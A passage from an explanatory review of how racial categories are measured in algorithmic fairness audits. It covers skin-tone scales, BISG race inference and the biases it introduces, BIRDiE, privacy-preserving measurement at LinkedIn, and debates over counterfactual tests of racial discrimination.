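Abdu and colleagues warn that researchers could choose how to classify people by race to get the result they want. The choice has a modest effect here, but the effect will grow as more people report several races. Software may also apply a rule that nobody chose. Mickel cites research in which image models tended to label multiracial people as members of a minority group, much like the old American rule of hypodescent.

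### Which kind of race matters for the harm?

The gaps of 14, 20 and 22 points are all arithmetically correct. To choose between them, an analyst has to consider construct validity, which is how well a variable captures what it is supposed to measure. Abigail Jacobs, one of Abdu's co-authors, and Hanna Wallach applied this idea from the social sciences to algorithmic fairness in 2021. Researchers cannot observe a construct such as poverty or race directly, so they have to measure it through something they can observe, such as an income or a ticked box. This always involves assumptions, which Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state so that others can test and challenge them.

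A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, but a reliable measurement isn't necessarily valid. If ten officers all record the same Cuban man as white, the record is reliable. It may also be a valid measure of how officers see him, but it is not a valid measure of what he calls himself.

As with the police stops discussed earlier, the right measure depends on how the harm happens.

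| Possible harm | Suitable measure | Why another measure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A security guard follows some customers around a shop | Observed race | The guard does not know what the customers call themselves |
| A camera fails to find faces in dim light | Skin tone | People who identify as Black range from very light to very dark |
| Hiring software marks down certain names | The race that people associate with the name | The software never sees the applicant's face |
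| A survey has no box that fits some people | Self-identification | An interviewer's guess would put them in a box anyway |

In the example with 900 defendants, self-reported race is the better measure of whether Hispanic people suffer more of the tool's mistakes, and it reveals the 30-point gap. If the concern is that judges are more lenient towards people they see as white, observed race would be better. But the officer's record may not show how the officer saw the person. The prison data from 6 of the 23 states that Finlay and colleagues examined had no Hispanic category, so an officer using a similar form would have to enter something else for a man he saw as Hispanic.

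Combining datasets can mix several definitions of race in one calculation. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) used three datasets, and so was limited to the categories that all three shared. In one, a national survey of drug use, people reported their own race. In another, a database of criminal records, it was unclear who had decided each person's race, and the database's creator had estimated who was Hispanic. If an analyst calculates arrest rates by dividing arrests from such records by drug users from such a survey, a man whom the police call white but who calls himself Hispanic is counted as white among the arrests and Hispanic among the drug users. The arrest rate will then be too high for white people and too low for Hispanic people, even if the police treat both groups alike. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026)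 shows that using guessed race causes a related problem, because each group's measured effect becomes a blend of several groups' effects.

Mickel proposes that developers fill in a questionnaire, called CIRCSheets, about which racial categories they used, why they chose them and who assigned people to them. Mickel completed one for the COMPAS data, and many of the answers were "unknown" or "unclear".

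### Skin tone instead of race

Many researchers who test face software measure skin tone instead of race. The best-known early example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. One program was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In passages that Abdu and colleagues quote, Buolamwini and Gebru give two reasons for using skin tone, which are that racial labels are unstable and that default camera settings suit lighter skin. The second reason connects the measure to the harm, because camera settings can cause errors that depend on skin tone.

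*Gender Shades* used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. Its six types are based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it distinguishes light skin tones more finely than dark ones. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a newer ten-shade scale, which Google has adopted for research on bias. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, found neighbouring shades on Monk's scale hard to tell apart when they sampled colours from pictures. They instead used software to find the skin in each picture and calculate its hue and its lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white.

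Some researchers still use skin tone as a proxy for race. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) does so on the grounds that nobody can reliably determine race from a picture, though it describes the proxy as imperfect. It also relies on FairFace's race labels, which crowd workers assigned by looking at pictures.

Measures of skin tone are not fully objective. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) cites survey data from the early 1990s in which white interviewers rated African Americans' skin as darker than African American interviewers did. African American interviewers also rated white respondents' skin as lighter than white interviewers did. Software avoids this problem, but shadows and lighting can distort its measurements.

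Even a perfect measurement of skin tone would miss many racial harms. Suppose a passport office's software wrongly decides that many East Asian applicants have their eyes closed. An audit by skin tone might find nothing wrong, because some East Asian and European people have equally light skin. An airport guard may treat a Nigerian man and a Tamil man differently even if they have the same skin tone. Skin tone also has no bearing on cases where someone rejects an application because of the name on it.

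### Pictures of people who do not exist

Researchers have fewer ways to define race when they study text-to-image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. As with cartoon characters, researchers can only measure how the people in the pictures look or what race viewers see them as.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) measures skin tone in generated pictures instead of inferring race from them. It can therefore show that changing the written instructions changes the range of skin tones, but not that a set of pictures has the right racial mix.

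Mucher and colleagues measured both. They gave three image generators 150 descriptions, such as "A person from Baltimore", and made 100 pictures from each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the pictures by apparent race. Observed race seems a sensible choice here, because a child who asks for pictures of lawyers learns from what the lawyers look like to her. But researchers must then choose whose impression to use. In a sample of 300 pictures, two members of the team agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.786) and with Gemini slightly less (0.715). For the label "Hispanic", agreement among all three was only 0.463, and Gemini often applied it to people the team saw as white.

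To compare each generator's pictures with US census figures, the team used total variation distance. This is half the sum of the differences between two sets of percentages:

Distance = ½ × Σ |share in the pictures − share in the census|

Suppose the census figures for a description are 70% white, 15% Black and 15% Hispanic, and Gemini labels the people in the pictures as 60% white, 15% Black and 25% Hispanic. The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. If human viewers agreed with Gemini except that they called two-fifths of its "Hispanic" people white, their labels would match the census shares and the distance would be zero.

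| Generator | Average distance from the census | Average skin lightness of people labelled Black |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 48.0 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 31.5 |

Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones. Its faces were also the most similar to one another, according to software that compared their features. A school that wanted the most diverse generator could therefore rank Stable Diffusion first or last, depending on which measure the school used.

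The census comparison also depends on the choice of country. Stable Diffusion produced many images of people whom Gemini labelled Asian, so its results were far from the American figures but would be closer to those for the whole world.

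## What goes wrong when race is guessed from names and addresses?

An auditor who wants to compare a lender's decisions by race often finds that the lender has no data on race. US law forbids racial discrimination in credit, but it also generally bars lenders from asking applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans about their race. Mortgages are the main exception. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, note a similar gap in health insurance, where plans can ask new members but not existing members about their race. Asking is also expensive, and some patients don't want to answer because they fear discrimination.

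Auditors who don't have data on race usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which calculates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. Marc Elliott and colleagues developed the method in 2008 and 2009 for research on health care.

### How BISG works

BISG combines two sets of census figures:

P(race *r* | surname *s*, area *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*), summed over every race *r′* on the list

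The first factor is the share of people with that surname who report race *r*. The second is the share of all people of race *r* in the country who live in that area.

Suppose 60% of people with the surname of the man from Broward County are Black and 40% are white. Suppose also that his area is home to 0.01% of all Black Americans and 0.04% of all white Americans.

Black: 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006

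White: 0.4 × 0.0004 = 0.00016

P(Black) = 0.00006 / (0.00006 + 0.00016) ≈ 27%

An analyst who uses a 50% cut-off to assign race would record him as white. If he moved to an area where the two shares were reversed, his probability of being Black would rise to 86%, and the same analyst would record him as Black.

Multiplying the two factors is only valid if surname and address are independent among people of the same race. Among white people, for example, being called Smith must be unrelated to where someone lives. This assumption is not quite true, because relatives who share a surname often live near one another. Broad categories make the problem worse. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have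 a high income.

BISG's probabilities are nevertheless fairly accurate on average when checked against self-reported race. The method has several variants. BIFSG adds first names. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census surname table with lists of names for each group. It performed as well as ordinary BISG on voter records from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also uses it to predict people's religious sect in Lebanon.

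The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally, which settled for $98 million in 2013. By 2016, cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota's finance company had followed. Republican staff in Congress called the method "junk science", and some studies found that it overstated racial gaps. Such federal cases have become less likely since the president's 2025 order against disparate impact claims, but state insurance regulators have taken an interest in the method.

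A 2021 Colorado law prohibits unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside data and algorithms. Under a 2023 draft rule, life insurers would have to guess applicants' race with BIFSG every year and test whether approvals and premiums differed by race. A statistically significant gap above a set size would lead to further tests to find which data had caused it. New York's 2024 guidance is looser. It encourages insurers to test for unequal outcomes and lets them infer race by "accepted statistical methodologies", without naming one.

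### Wrong labels can shrink a gap or widen it

Suppose Black customers pay an insurer 120 on average and white customers pay 100, so the true gap is 20. An auditor has only race labels guessed from names and addresses. Of the people labelled Black, 80% are Black and the rest are white. Of the people labelled white, 10% are Black.

Average for the "Black" group: 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 100 = 116

Average for the "white" group: 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 100 = 102

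The auditor measures a gap of 14 because each labelled group is a mixture of races. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference in the two groups' Black shares, or 20 × (0.8 − 0.1). Xi Xin, Giles Hooker and Fei Huang derive the general version in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The calculation assumes that mislabelled people pay the same on average as everyone else of their own race.

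The three researchers then turned to real addresses, using data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium quoted in their ZIP code. Every quote assumed a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so the premiums differed only by ZIP code, age and gender. The researchers also assigned each voter the most likely race according to BIFSG. About 74% of the voters labelled Black had said they were Black. But the method identified only 65% of all the Black voters, and it labelled most of the Black voters it missed as white.

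The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters.

| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mixed groups alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column shows the result if mislabelled people had paid the average for their own race. Every gap shrinks, as in the example. But with the actual premiums, guessing race made the Black–white gap look 29% wider than it was. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still too wide, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

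The likely reason is that BIFSG and the insurers both use the address. BIFSG is more likely to label a Black voter white in a mostly white ZIP code, and a white voter Black in a mostly Black one. If premiums are higher in Black areas, the group labelled Black loses some of its cheapest policies and gains some expensive ones. Xin and colleagues found that the errors were larger where one race predominated. Even after they accounted for each ZIP code's racial make-up and income, the remaining errors were correlated with the part of the premium that self-reported race did not explain. The explanation fits these results well, but a correlation across 100 ZIP codes does not prove it.

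An insurance regulator can't easily correct for this error, because its size and direction depend on how the insurer sets its prices. A rule like Colorado's draft could flag an insurer whose actual gap was below the limit or miss one whose actual gap was above it.

### Cut-offs and weights

Chen and colleagues use an invented city with two neighbourhoods to explain why a cut-off can exaggerate a gap. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points.

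An auditor who knows only the addresses and uses a 50% cut-off assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to the advantaged group and everyone in the poor one to the disadvantaged group. The auditor then measures approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. In a second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood but still approves more people in the rich one. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor measures 46.

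Chen and colleagues propose weighting people by their probability of belonging to each race instead of assigning each person to a single race. Each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an advantaged applicant and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. In the first example, this gives approval rates of 70% and 30%, which is exactly right.

Weighting works there because the lender looks only at the neighbourhood. If the lender also prefers white applicants to their Black neighbours, weighting counts part of each applicant's outcome towards both groups, so the measured gap shrinks. Weighting assumes that race makes no further difference to the outcome once the auditor knows someone's surname and address. Discrimination between neighbours of different races usually violates that assumption, so weighting tends to understate the kind of discrimination most auditors are looking for.

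Chen and colleagues tested cut-offs and weighting on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. They guessed race from the census tract alone, because the public data contained no names. Cut-offs overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and stricter cut-offs generally overstated them more. A 90% cut-off also left 63% of applicants without an assigned race, which excluded them from the audit. Weighting understated the gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

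For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, weighting produced estimates that were only slightly too low, while the cut-offs produced some that were too high and others that were too low. An auditor therefore can't apply the same correction to every group.

### How one set of decisions can fit many gaps

Suppose 200 people from one neighbourhood apply for a loan. 100 have a surname whose bearers are 80% Black and 20% white, and the other 100 have a surname whose bearers are 20% Black and 80% white. The lender approves 46 people with the first surname and 64 with the second.

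A lender might approve 40% of Black applicants and 70% of white ones, regardless of surname. If 80% of the applicants with one surname are Black and 20% are white, the lender would approve 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46 of every 100. For a surname with the reverse split, it would approve 64 of every 100. Comparing the two surnames would show a gap of 18 points, but the true gap between Black and white applicants would be 30 points.

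The lender may instead dislike the first surname and treat everyone who has it alike. It would then approve 0.8 × 46 + 0.2 × 64 = 49.6% of Black applicants and 60.4% of white ones, a gap of 10.8 points. The auditor sees the same data in both cases.

| What the auditor does | White approval rate minus Black approval rate |
|---|---|
| Uses a 50% cut-off | 18 points |
| Weights by probability | 10.8 points |
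| Assumes that surnames have no effect of their own | 30 points |
| Makes no assumption | Anywhere from −22 to 58 points |

The ranges in the last row come from counting. Only 20 white applicants have the first surname, so at least 26 and possibly all 46 of its approvals went to Black applicants. Between 0 and 20 of the second surname's approvals went to Black applicants. The lender therefore approved between 26 and 66 of the 100 Black applicants. The rest of the 110 approvals, between 44 and 84, went to the 100 white applicants.

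Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that unless proxies such as names and addresses predict either race or the outcome perfectly, several estimates of the gap between racial groups will fit the data equally well. Collecting more data of the same kind will not reveal which estimate is correct. They recommend reporting the whole range, a practice called partial identification.

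The range may be too wide to be useful. Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. When they compared each race with the others combined, every range contained both the true gap and zero. When they also assumed that race and approval rates change smoothly with income, one range narrowed enough to suggest that white applicants were approved at least about as often as Black applicants.

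Better proxies gave a clearer result in a second test, of a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The researchers guessed patients' race from gene variants that differ in frequency between groups and also affect the dose people need. The range showed that the formula was less likely to identify the need for a high dose in Asian patients than in other patients. It remained unclear whether the formula treated Black and white patients differently. Lenders don't have their customers' genotypes, so their auditors will mostly have to rely on weaker proxies, as in the mortgage test.

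### The BIRDiE correction

An auditor who wants a single figure has to add an assumption. BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), the method that McCartan and colleagues propose, assumes that surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. In the example, this rules out the possibility that the lender dislikes the first surname itself. The 18-point difference between the surnames must then come from the 60-point difference in their Black shares, so the racial gap is 18 / 0.6 = 30 points. BIRDiE applies the same reasoning to large numbers of surnames and places.

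McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file, where the share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. The most common way of using BISG gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5. They then applied BIRDiE to US tax records, which don't include race, and estimated that Black and Hispanic taxpayers are far less likely than white and Asian taxpayers to claim the mortgage interest deduction. Differences in home ownership could not fully explain this.

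BIRDiE's assumption is usually more plausible than weighting's, since race affects people's lives in many ways that a surname and an address do not capture. But BIRDiE's assumption fails if someone discriminates by name. It can also fail within a broad group such as Asian Americans, whose surnames are associated with different national origins and incomes. McCartan and colleagues offer an adjustment that uses information about which names belong to which ethnic groups. They also accept that weighting's assumption may be more plausible when a manager reads job applications on paper.

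*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) offers a simpler regression with a similar purpose. Its basic form assumes that surname and address affect the outcome only through race. The paper cites a simulation in which a comparable regression measured the racial gap correctly when a lender added a fee based on race, but not when the fee depended on the neighbourhood's income. Its remedy is to guess race from the surname alone, which makes the estimate less precise.

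In a test on partly simulated Los Angeles mortgage data, the regression method's typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for weighting. Some of the improvement came from better starting probabilities, which took income into account, rather than from the regression itself.

### Measuring gaps without storing anyone's race

Even an accurate guess can harm someone if a company stores it and later uses it for another purpose. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system LinkedIn has built that calculates racial gaps without keeping a race label for any member.

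About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race in a voluntary survey, but they are not typical of its members. Around 35% of the white respondents held senior jobs, compared with an estimated 23% of white members in general. LinkedIn therefore also uses BISG, and splits the work between a testing team and the product team whose system is being tested.

1. The testing team calculates each member's BISG probabilities and combines them with the survey answers. It first changes about 5% of the answers at random, so that nobody can be certain what any member said. It also blurs the most confident probabilities.
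2. Both teams encrypt the members' identification numbers, one after the other. The result is the same whichever team goes first, so they can match their records without revealing who is in them. They then delete the numbers.
3. The product team encrypts its results in a form that allows addition and multiplication. The testing team can weight the results by race and add them up without being able to read them.
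4. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group, and the teams delete the individual data and the keys.

LinkedIn used the system to test two ranking models and found no statistically significant racial gaps. For the model that ranked members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American people, as a single group, with everyone else. For the model that recommended items to members, it compared all six of its racial categories.

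These results are fairly weak evidence of equal treatment. The system weights people by their estimated probability of belonging to each race, which tends to understate gaps. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members whose names and addresses fit several races pull the measured gaps towards zero. They also acknowledge that their margins of error leave out the errors in BISG. LinkedIn counts a gap only when the groups' margins of error do not overlap, and a direct test of the difference can detect gaps that this rule misses.

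In the second test, every group's score was below 80% of the model's overall score, which suggests that the people tested differed from the model's other users. BISG works only for the United States, and LinkedIn also had to exclude residents of some states because of privacy laws.

The encryption seems to work. On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003. Encryption solves the problem of storing sensitive guesses, but the guesses are as uncertain as before. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could instead hold people's own answers about their race and run the tests without showing those answers to the company. That would avoid guessing for everyone who answered, though some people would still refuse.

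### Is self-reported race the right standard?

In nearly all these studies, a guess counts as correct if it matches the race people report for themselves, and several call this a person's "true" race. That standard makes sense for finding out whether people who call themselves Black pay more for insurance. But in cases of discrimination, such as in police stops, the race that others perceive may matter more.

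If a white woman marries and takes the surname Hernández, a method based on surnames will probably label her Hispanic. A researcher who compares that label with how she identifies herself will count an error. But if a recruiter rejects her application because of her name, the label is closer to how the recruiter saw her than her own answer is. The same method would probably fail to label a Black woman called Smith as Black. She might get past this recruiter and then be turned away by a landlord who meets her in person.

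A name-based proxy is therefore most useful when the decision-maker, such as a recruiter, also had only the name. Even then, BISG uses the races that people with each surname report to the census, which may differ from the race the recruiter assumed. A recruiter may not know, for example, that a certain surname is mostly Black. It would be better to ask a sample of recruiters what race they associate with each name. BIRDiE is a poor choice for an audit of such decisions because it assumes that nobody reacts to the name.

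Race inferred from photographs might be closer to the race that other people perceive. Fisher and colleagues report a study by Greenwald and colleagues of small-business loan applications made through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. The racial gap in approvals was 1.4 percentage points when the researchers used BISG and 2.3 points when they inferred race from images. Appearance may have mattered to the lenders, but only if they saw the applicants or their pictures. The images may also have predicted how applicants identified themselves better than BISG did, in which case the larger gap is weak evidence about the role of perception.

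Addresses are harder to defend as a measure of perceived race. When the man from Broward moved house, BISG's estimate of the probability that he was Black rose from 27% to 86%, although he looked the same and would have reported the same race. BISG can use his address only because Americans live in segregated neighbourhoods, and it is least accurate for people whose neighbours are mostly of another race. If a bank refuses a Black family a loan because they want to buy in a white suburb, an auditor using BISG may count the family as white.

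When a lender avoids a whole neighbourhood because Black people live there, the relevant fact about an applicant is their address. White residents lose out too, as in the earlier example of the divided city. An auditor can look for this by comparing approval rates in neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups, without guessing any resident's race.

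## Can a test ask how someone would have been treated had their race been different?

Comparing neighbourhoods can show that a lender avoids Black areas, but not whether the lender would have approved a particular rejected applicant if they had been white. That is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened if something had been different. Many lawyers and social scientists define discrimination in terms of such questions.

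In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US federal appeals court said that the central question in any employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) notes that legal scholars do not consider the ruling especially influential, though counterfactual readings of the law are common. The main US employment statute requires less than the court's test, because race only has to be one motivating factor among several, as *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) points out.

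A court cannot rerun a hiring decision with an applicant of another race, so judges often infer discrimination by ruling out other explanations. Rose explains that if an employer rejects a qualified Black applicant and keeps looking for people with similar qualifications, the court presumes discrimination unless the employer gives a legitimate reason.

Experimenters can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning a signal of race. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 made-up résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding name, such as Emily or Greg, or a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a rate about 50% higher for white-sounding names.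 Because the names were random, better qualifications cannot explain the gap.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the same idea into a test for algorithms. A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

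Here *A* is the person's race, *X* is everything else on record about them, and *U* stands for background factors that neither race nor the recorded facts cause. The arrow means "set race to this value". The equation must hold for every possible prediction *y* and every other race *a′*. Checking it takes three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors from their record.
2. Set their race to a different value.
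3. Work out how this would have changed the rest of their record, and run the system on the result.

Without the last step, the test would only change the entry in the race column, and any race-blind system would pass automatically. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) adds that if analysts ignore the connections between features, counterfactual fairness becomes indistinguishable from individual fairness, the rule that similar people should get similar predictions.

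The race-blind lender in the divided city gave southerners a 15% risk of default and northerners 7%. A Black southerner might well have lived in the north if he had been white. In that city, 80% of Black borrowers and 20% of white borrowers live in the south. If everyone who would live there as a white person would also live there as a Black person, then 20 in every 80 Black southerners, or a quarter, would have stayed:

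Average score if white = 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 7% = 9%

The model fails the test, although race is not one of its inputs. But the 9% depends on an assumption that no one can check using the lender's data. If the address someone would have had as a white person is unrelated to their actual one, only 20% would have stayed in the south, and the average would be 8.6%. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and say that analysts should treat such models as provisional. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) observes that anyone using the test has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours.

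A system is sure to pass if it uses only information that race does not affect, but few records contain much of that. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. They thought that race and sex had affected both the students' entrance exam scores and their earlier grades, so they used these to estimate a hidden quantity, "knowledge", and based the prediction on that alone. The typical error rose modestly, from 0.873 for a model using everything to 0.929. However, their model assumes that knowledge is unrelated to race, which excludes the possibility that unequal schools affect what students know as well as how they score.

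### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this approach is based on a misunderstanding of race. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats white men. Kohler-Hausmann thinks résumé experiments likewise treat race as something a person could change while remaining otherwise the same, which reduces it to outward signs such as skin colour or a name. If slavery, segregation and unequal schooling created the racial categories, then race also includes what those signs mean.

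Suppose a résumé lists a degree from a well-known university and an address in a mostly white suburb, and a researcher changes only the name, from "Jamal" to "Greg". If unequal access to such universities and suburbs is part of what race is, the two résumés describe different achievements. Jamal probably faced more obstacles, and an employer who knew this might reasonably think him the stronger candidate, so equal callback rates would not prove equal treatment.

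Phenomenal World explains why researchers compare the names Greg and Jamal and not Katie and Claire. Employers might slightly prefer Katies to Claires, which would be irrational, but hardly anyone would call it a serious injustice. The comparison between Greg and Jamal matters because of what it means to be white or Black in the United States. This is a good account of why the result is important, but it does not show that the experiment failed to detect anything.

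The objection has more force against the lending test, where the analyst must decide how the borrower's address relates to his race. The address could be a control, which the analyst holds fixed, an effect of race, or a constitutive feature, which is part of what it is to be Black in that city.

| How the analyst treats the address | What changes if a Black southerner becomes white | His score |
|---|---|---|
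| As a control | Race only | Stays at 15% |
| As an effect of race | Race, and for three-quarters of such people the address | Falls from 15% to 9% on average |
| As part of race | Race and address together | Falls from 15% to 7% |

The lender's model and data are the same in every row. An auditor who treats the address as a control will find nothing wrong, but one who treats it as part of race will find an 8-point gap.

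### The argument from modularity

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann trace the problem to an assumption behind causal diagrams, which show causes and effects as points joined by arrows. They use a well-known example about sex from the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places, and it vanished within departments. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect of sex, an analyst imagines everyone applying to the same department and then changes only the applicants' sex.

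This works only if the diagram is modular, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, and they say the same of race. Applied to Jamal, the argument runs as follows:

1. An employer discriminated against Jamal because of his race only if his race caused the rejection.
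2. In a causal model, his race caused the rejection only if changing his race alone would have changed the outcome.
3. Changing his race alone requires modularity, so race must be separable from the model's other variables, such as his school and neighbourhood.
4. If race is socially constructed, those other variables partly constitute it.
5. Nobody can change a thing while holding fixed what constitutes it.
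6. Race is therefore not modular, and the model cannot show whether it caused the rejection.

The argument's weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. If school and neighbourhood are only part of what constitutes race, an analyst could hold them fixed and change the rest. Segregated housing may help make Black Americans a racial group even if some Black people live outside segregated areas, as Haslanger's definition by social position would allow. In the divided city, some northerners are Black and some southerners are white, so race and address can vary separately. The argument therefore seems stronger against claims to have isolated the whole of race than against every claim that race caused something.

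Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest drawing diagrams of what constitutes a group instead of what it causes. Such a diagram would help people debate what fair treatment of the group requires, but it would not show why this employer rejected Jamal.

### Testing perceptions, components or signals

Several writers have tried to keep the causal question by asking about something narrower than race. In 2011 the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the perception of race. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race, but can change what race an employer thinks the applicant is. Anything settled before the employer opens the résumé, such as the applicant's schooling, can stay the same. Kusner and colleagues also interpret experiments that vary applicants' names this way.

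Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving race also changes how people interpret everything else. They imagine a prosecutor reading about two men, one Black and one white, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor is surprised that the white man was there, but not that the Black man was. Matching the men on location has therefore made them differ in how unusual their presence there seems.

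They apply this to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when the alleged offences and the number of previous arrests were the same. The team took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging decisions. But if police arrest Black people more readily, a previous arrest is weaker evidence against a Black person than against a white person. Whether prosecutors should allow for that is a moral question that the similar charging rates don't settle.

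Bertrand and Mullainathan's results suggest that employers, too, interpret the same facts differently depending on race. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. This supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account of perception, and shows that an experiment can measure the effect they describe if it varies the qualifications as well as the names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute only the idea that good method alone supports the moral conclusions people draw from much of this research, not the conclusions themselves.

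Perception is less help with the lender, because a race-blind program does not perceive anyone's race.

In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a bundle of sticks, or components, such as skin colour, dialect, name and neighbourhood. Researchers can change one component and leave the rest alone. Bertrand and Mullainathan in effect did this with two components by assigning both names and addresses at random. An address in a richer or whiter neighbourhood brought more callbacks, and it helped applicants with Black-sounding names no more than the others. This is evidence that at least these two components can have separate effects. But it does not show which effects are effects of race, because someone still has to decide whether a trait such as neighbourhood counts as a component of race.

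The philosopher Naftali Weinberger focuses on signals of race. Putting "Jamal" on a résumé changes a signal without changing any real person's schooling or neighbourhood, so the experiment does not require race itself to be modular. This seems the most accurate description of what Bertrand and Mullainathan did, but it leaves open what an employer infers from the name. Rose cites research by S. Michael Gaddis on the names Bria and Tamika. About 80% of girls with either name are Black according to birth records, but the mothers of Brias are nearly four times as likely as the mothers of Tamikas to have attended college. Almost 90% of the people Gaddis surveyed associated Tamika with being Black, and fewer than 30% did so for Bria.

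An employer who rejects an applicant named Tamika might be reacting to her apparent class. A researcher could try to rule this out by using only names that educated Black parents choose, but employers would then often not realize that the applicant was Black. For Rose, a name is a good test only if it changes the race employers perceive and affects their decisions in no other way. That is hard to achieve in a country where people judge race partly by class.

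An address can also signal race in the lender's model. Purging methods remove that signal, but the 2-point difference between south and north remains, and someone who counts the neighbourhood itself as part of race would object to that too.

### Race as a summary of other features

In 2025 Milan Mossé, Kara Schechtman, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard proposed a model in which race consists of other features but can still be a cause. They treat race as an abstraction, a higher-level variable that summarises lower-level ones. Similarly, total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol, so nobody can change the total while holding every kind fixed. Doctors can still ask how the total affects the heart, as long as they do not count it as a separate cause alongside its parts.

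An analyst using the model first states which detailed features make up race and which make up other things, such as qualifications. The analyst also states which combinations of the race features count as Black and which as white. Changing someone's race then means changing those features to a combination that counts as the other race. Each feature belongs to only one summary, such as race or qualifications, so the analyst can change race without changing qualifications, which restores modularity among the summaries.

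The following figures are for an imaginary employer who receives résumés that all show the same experience.

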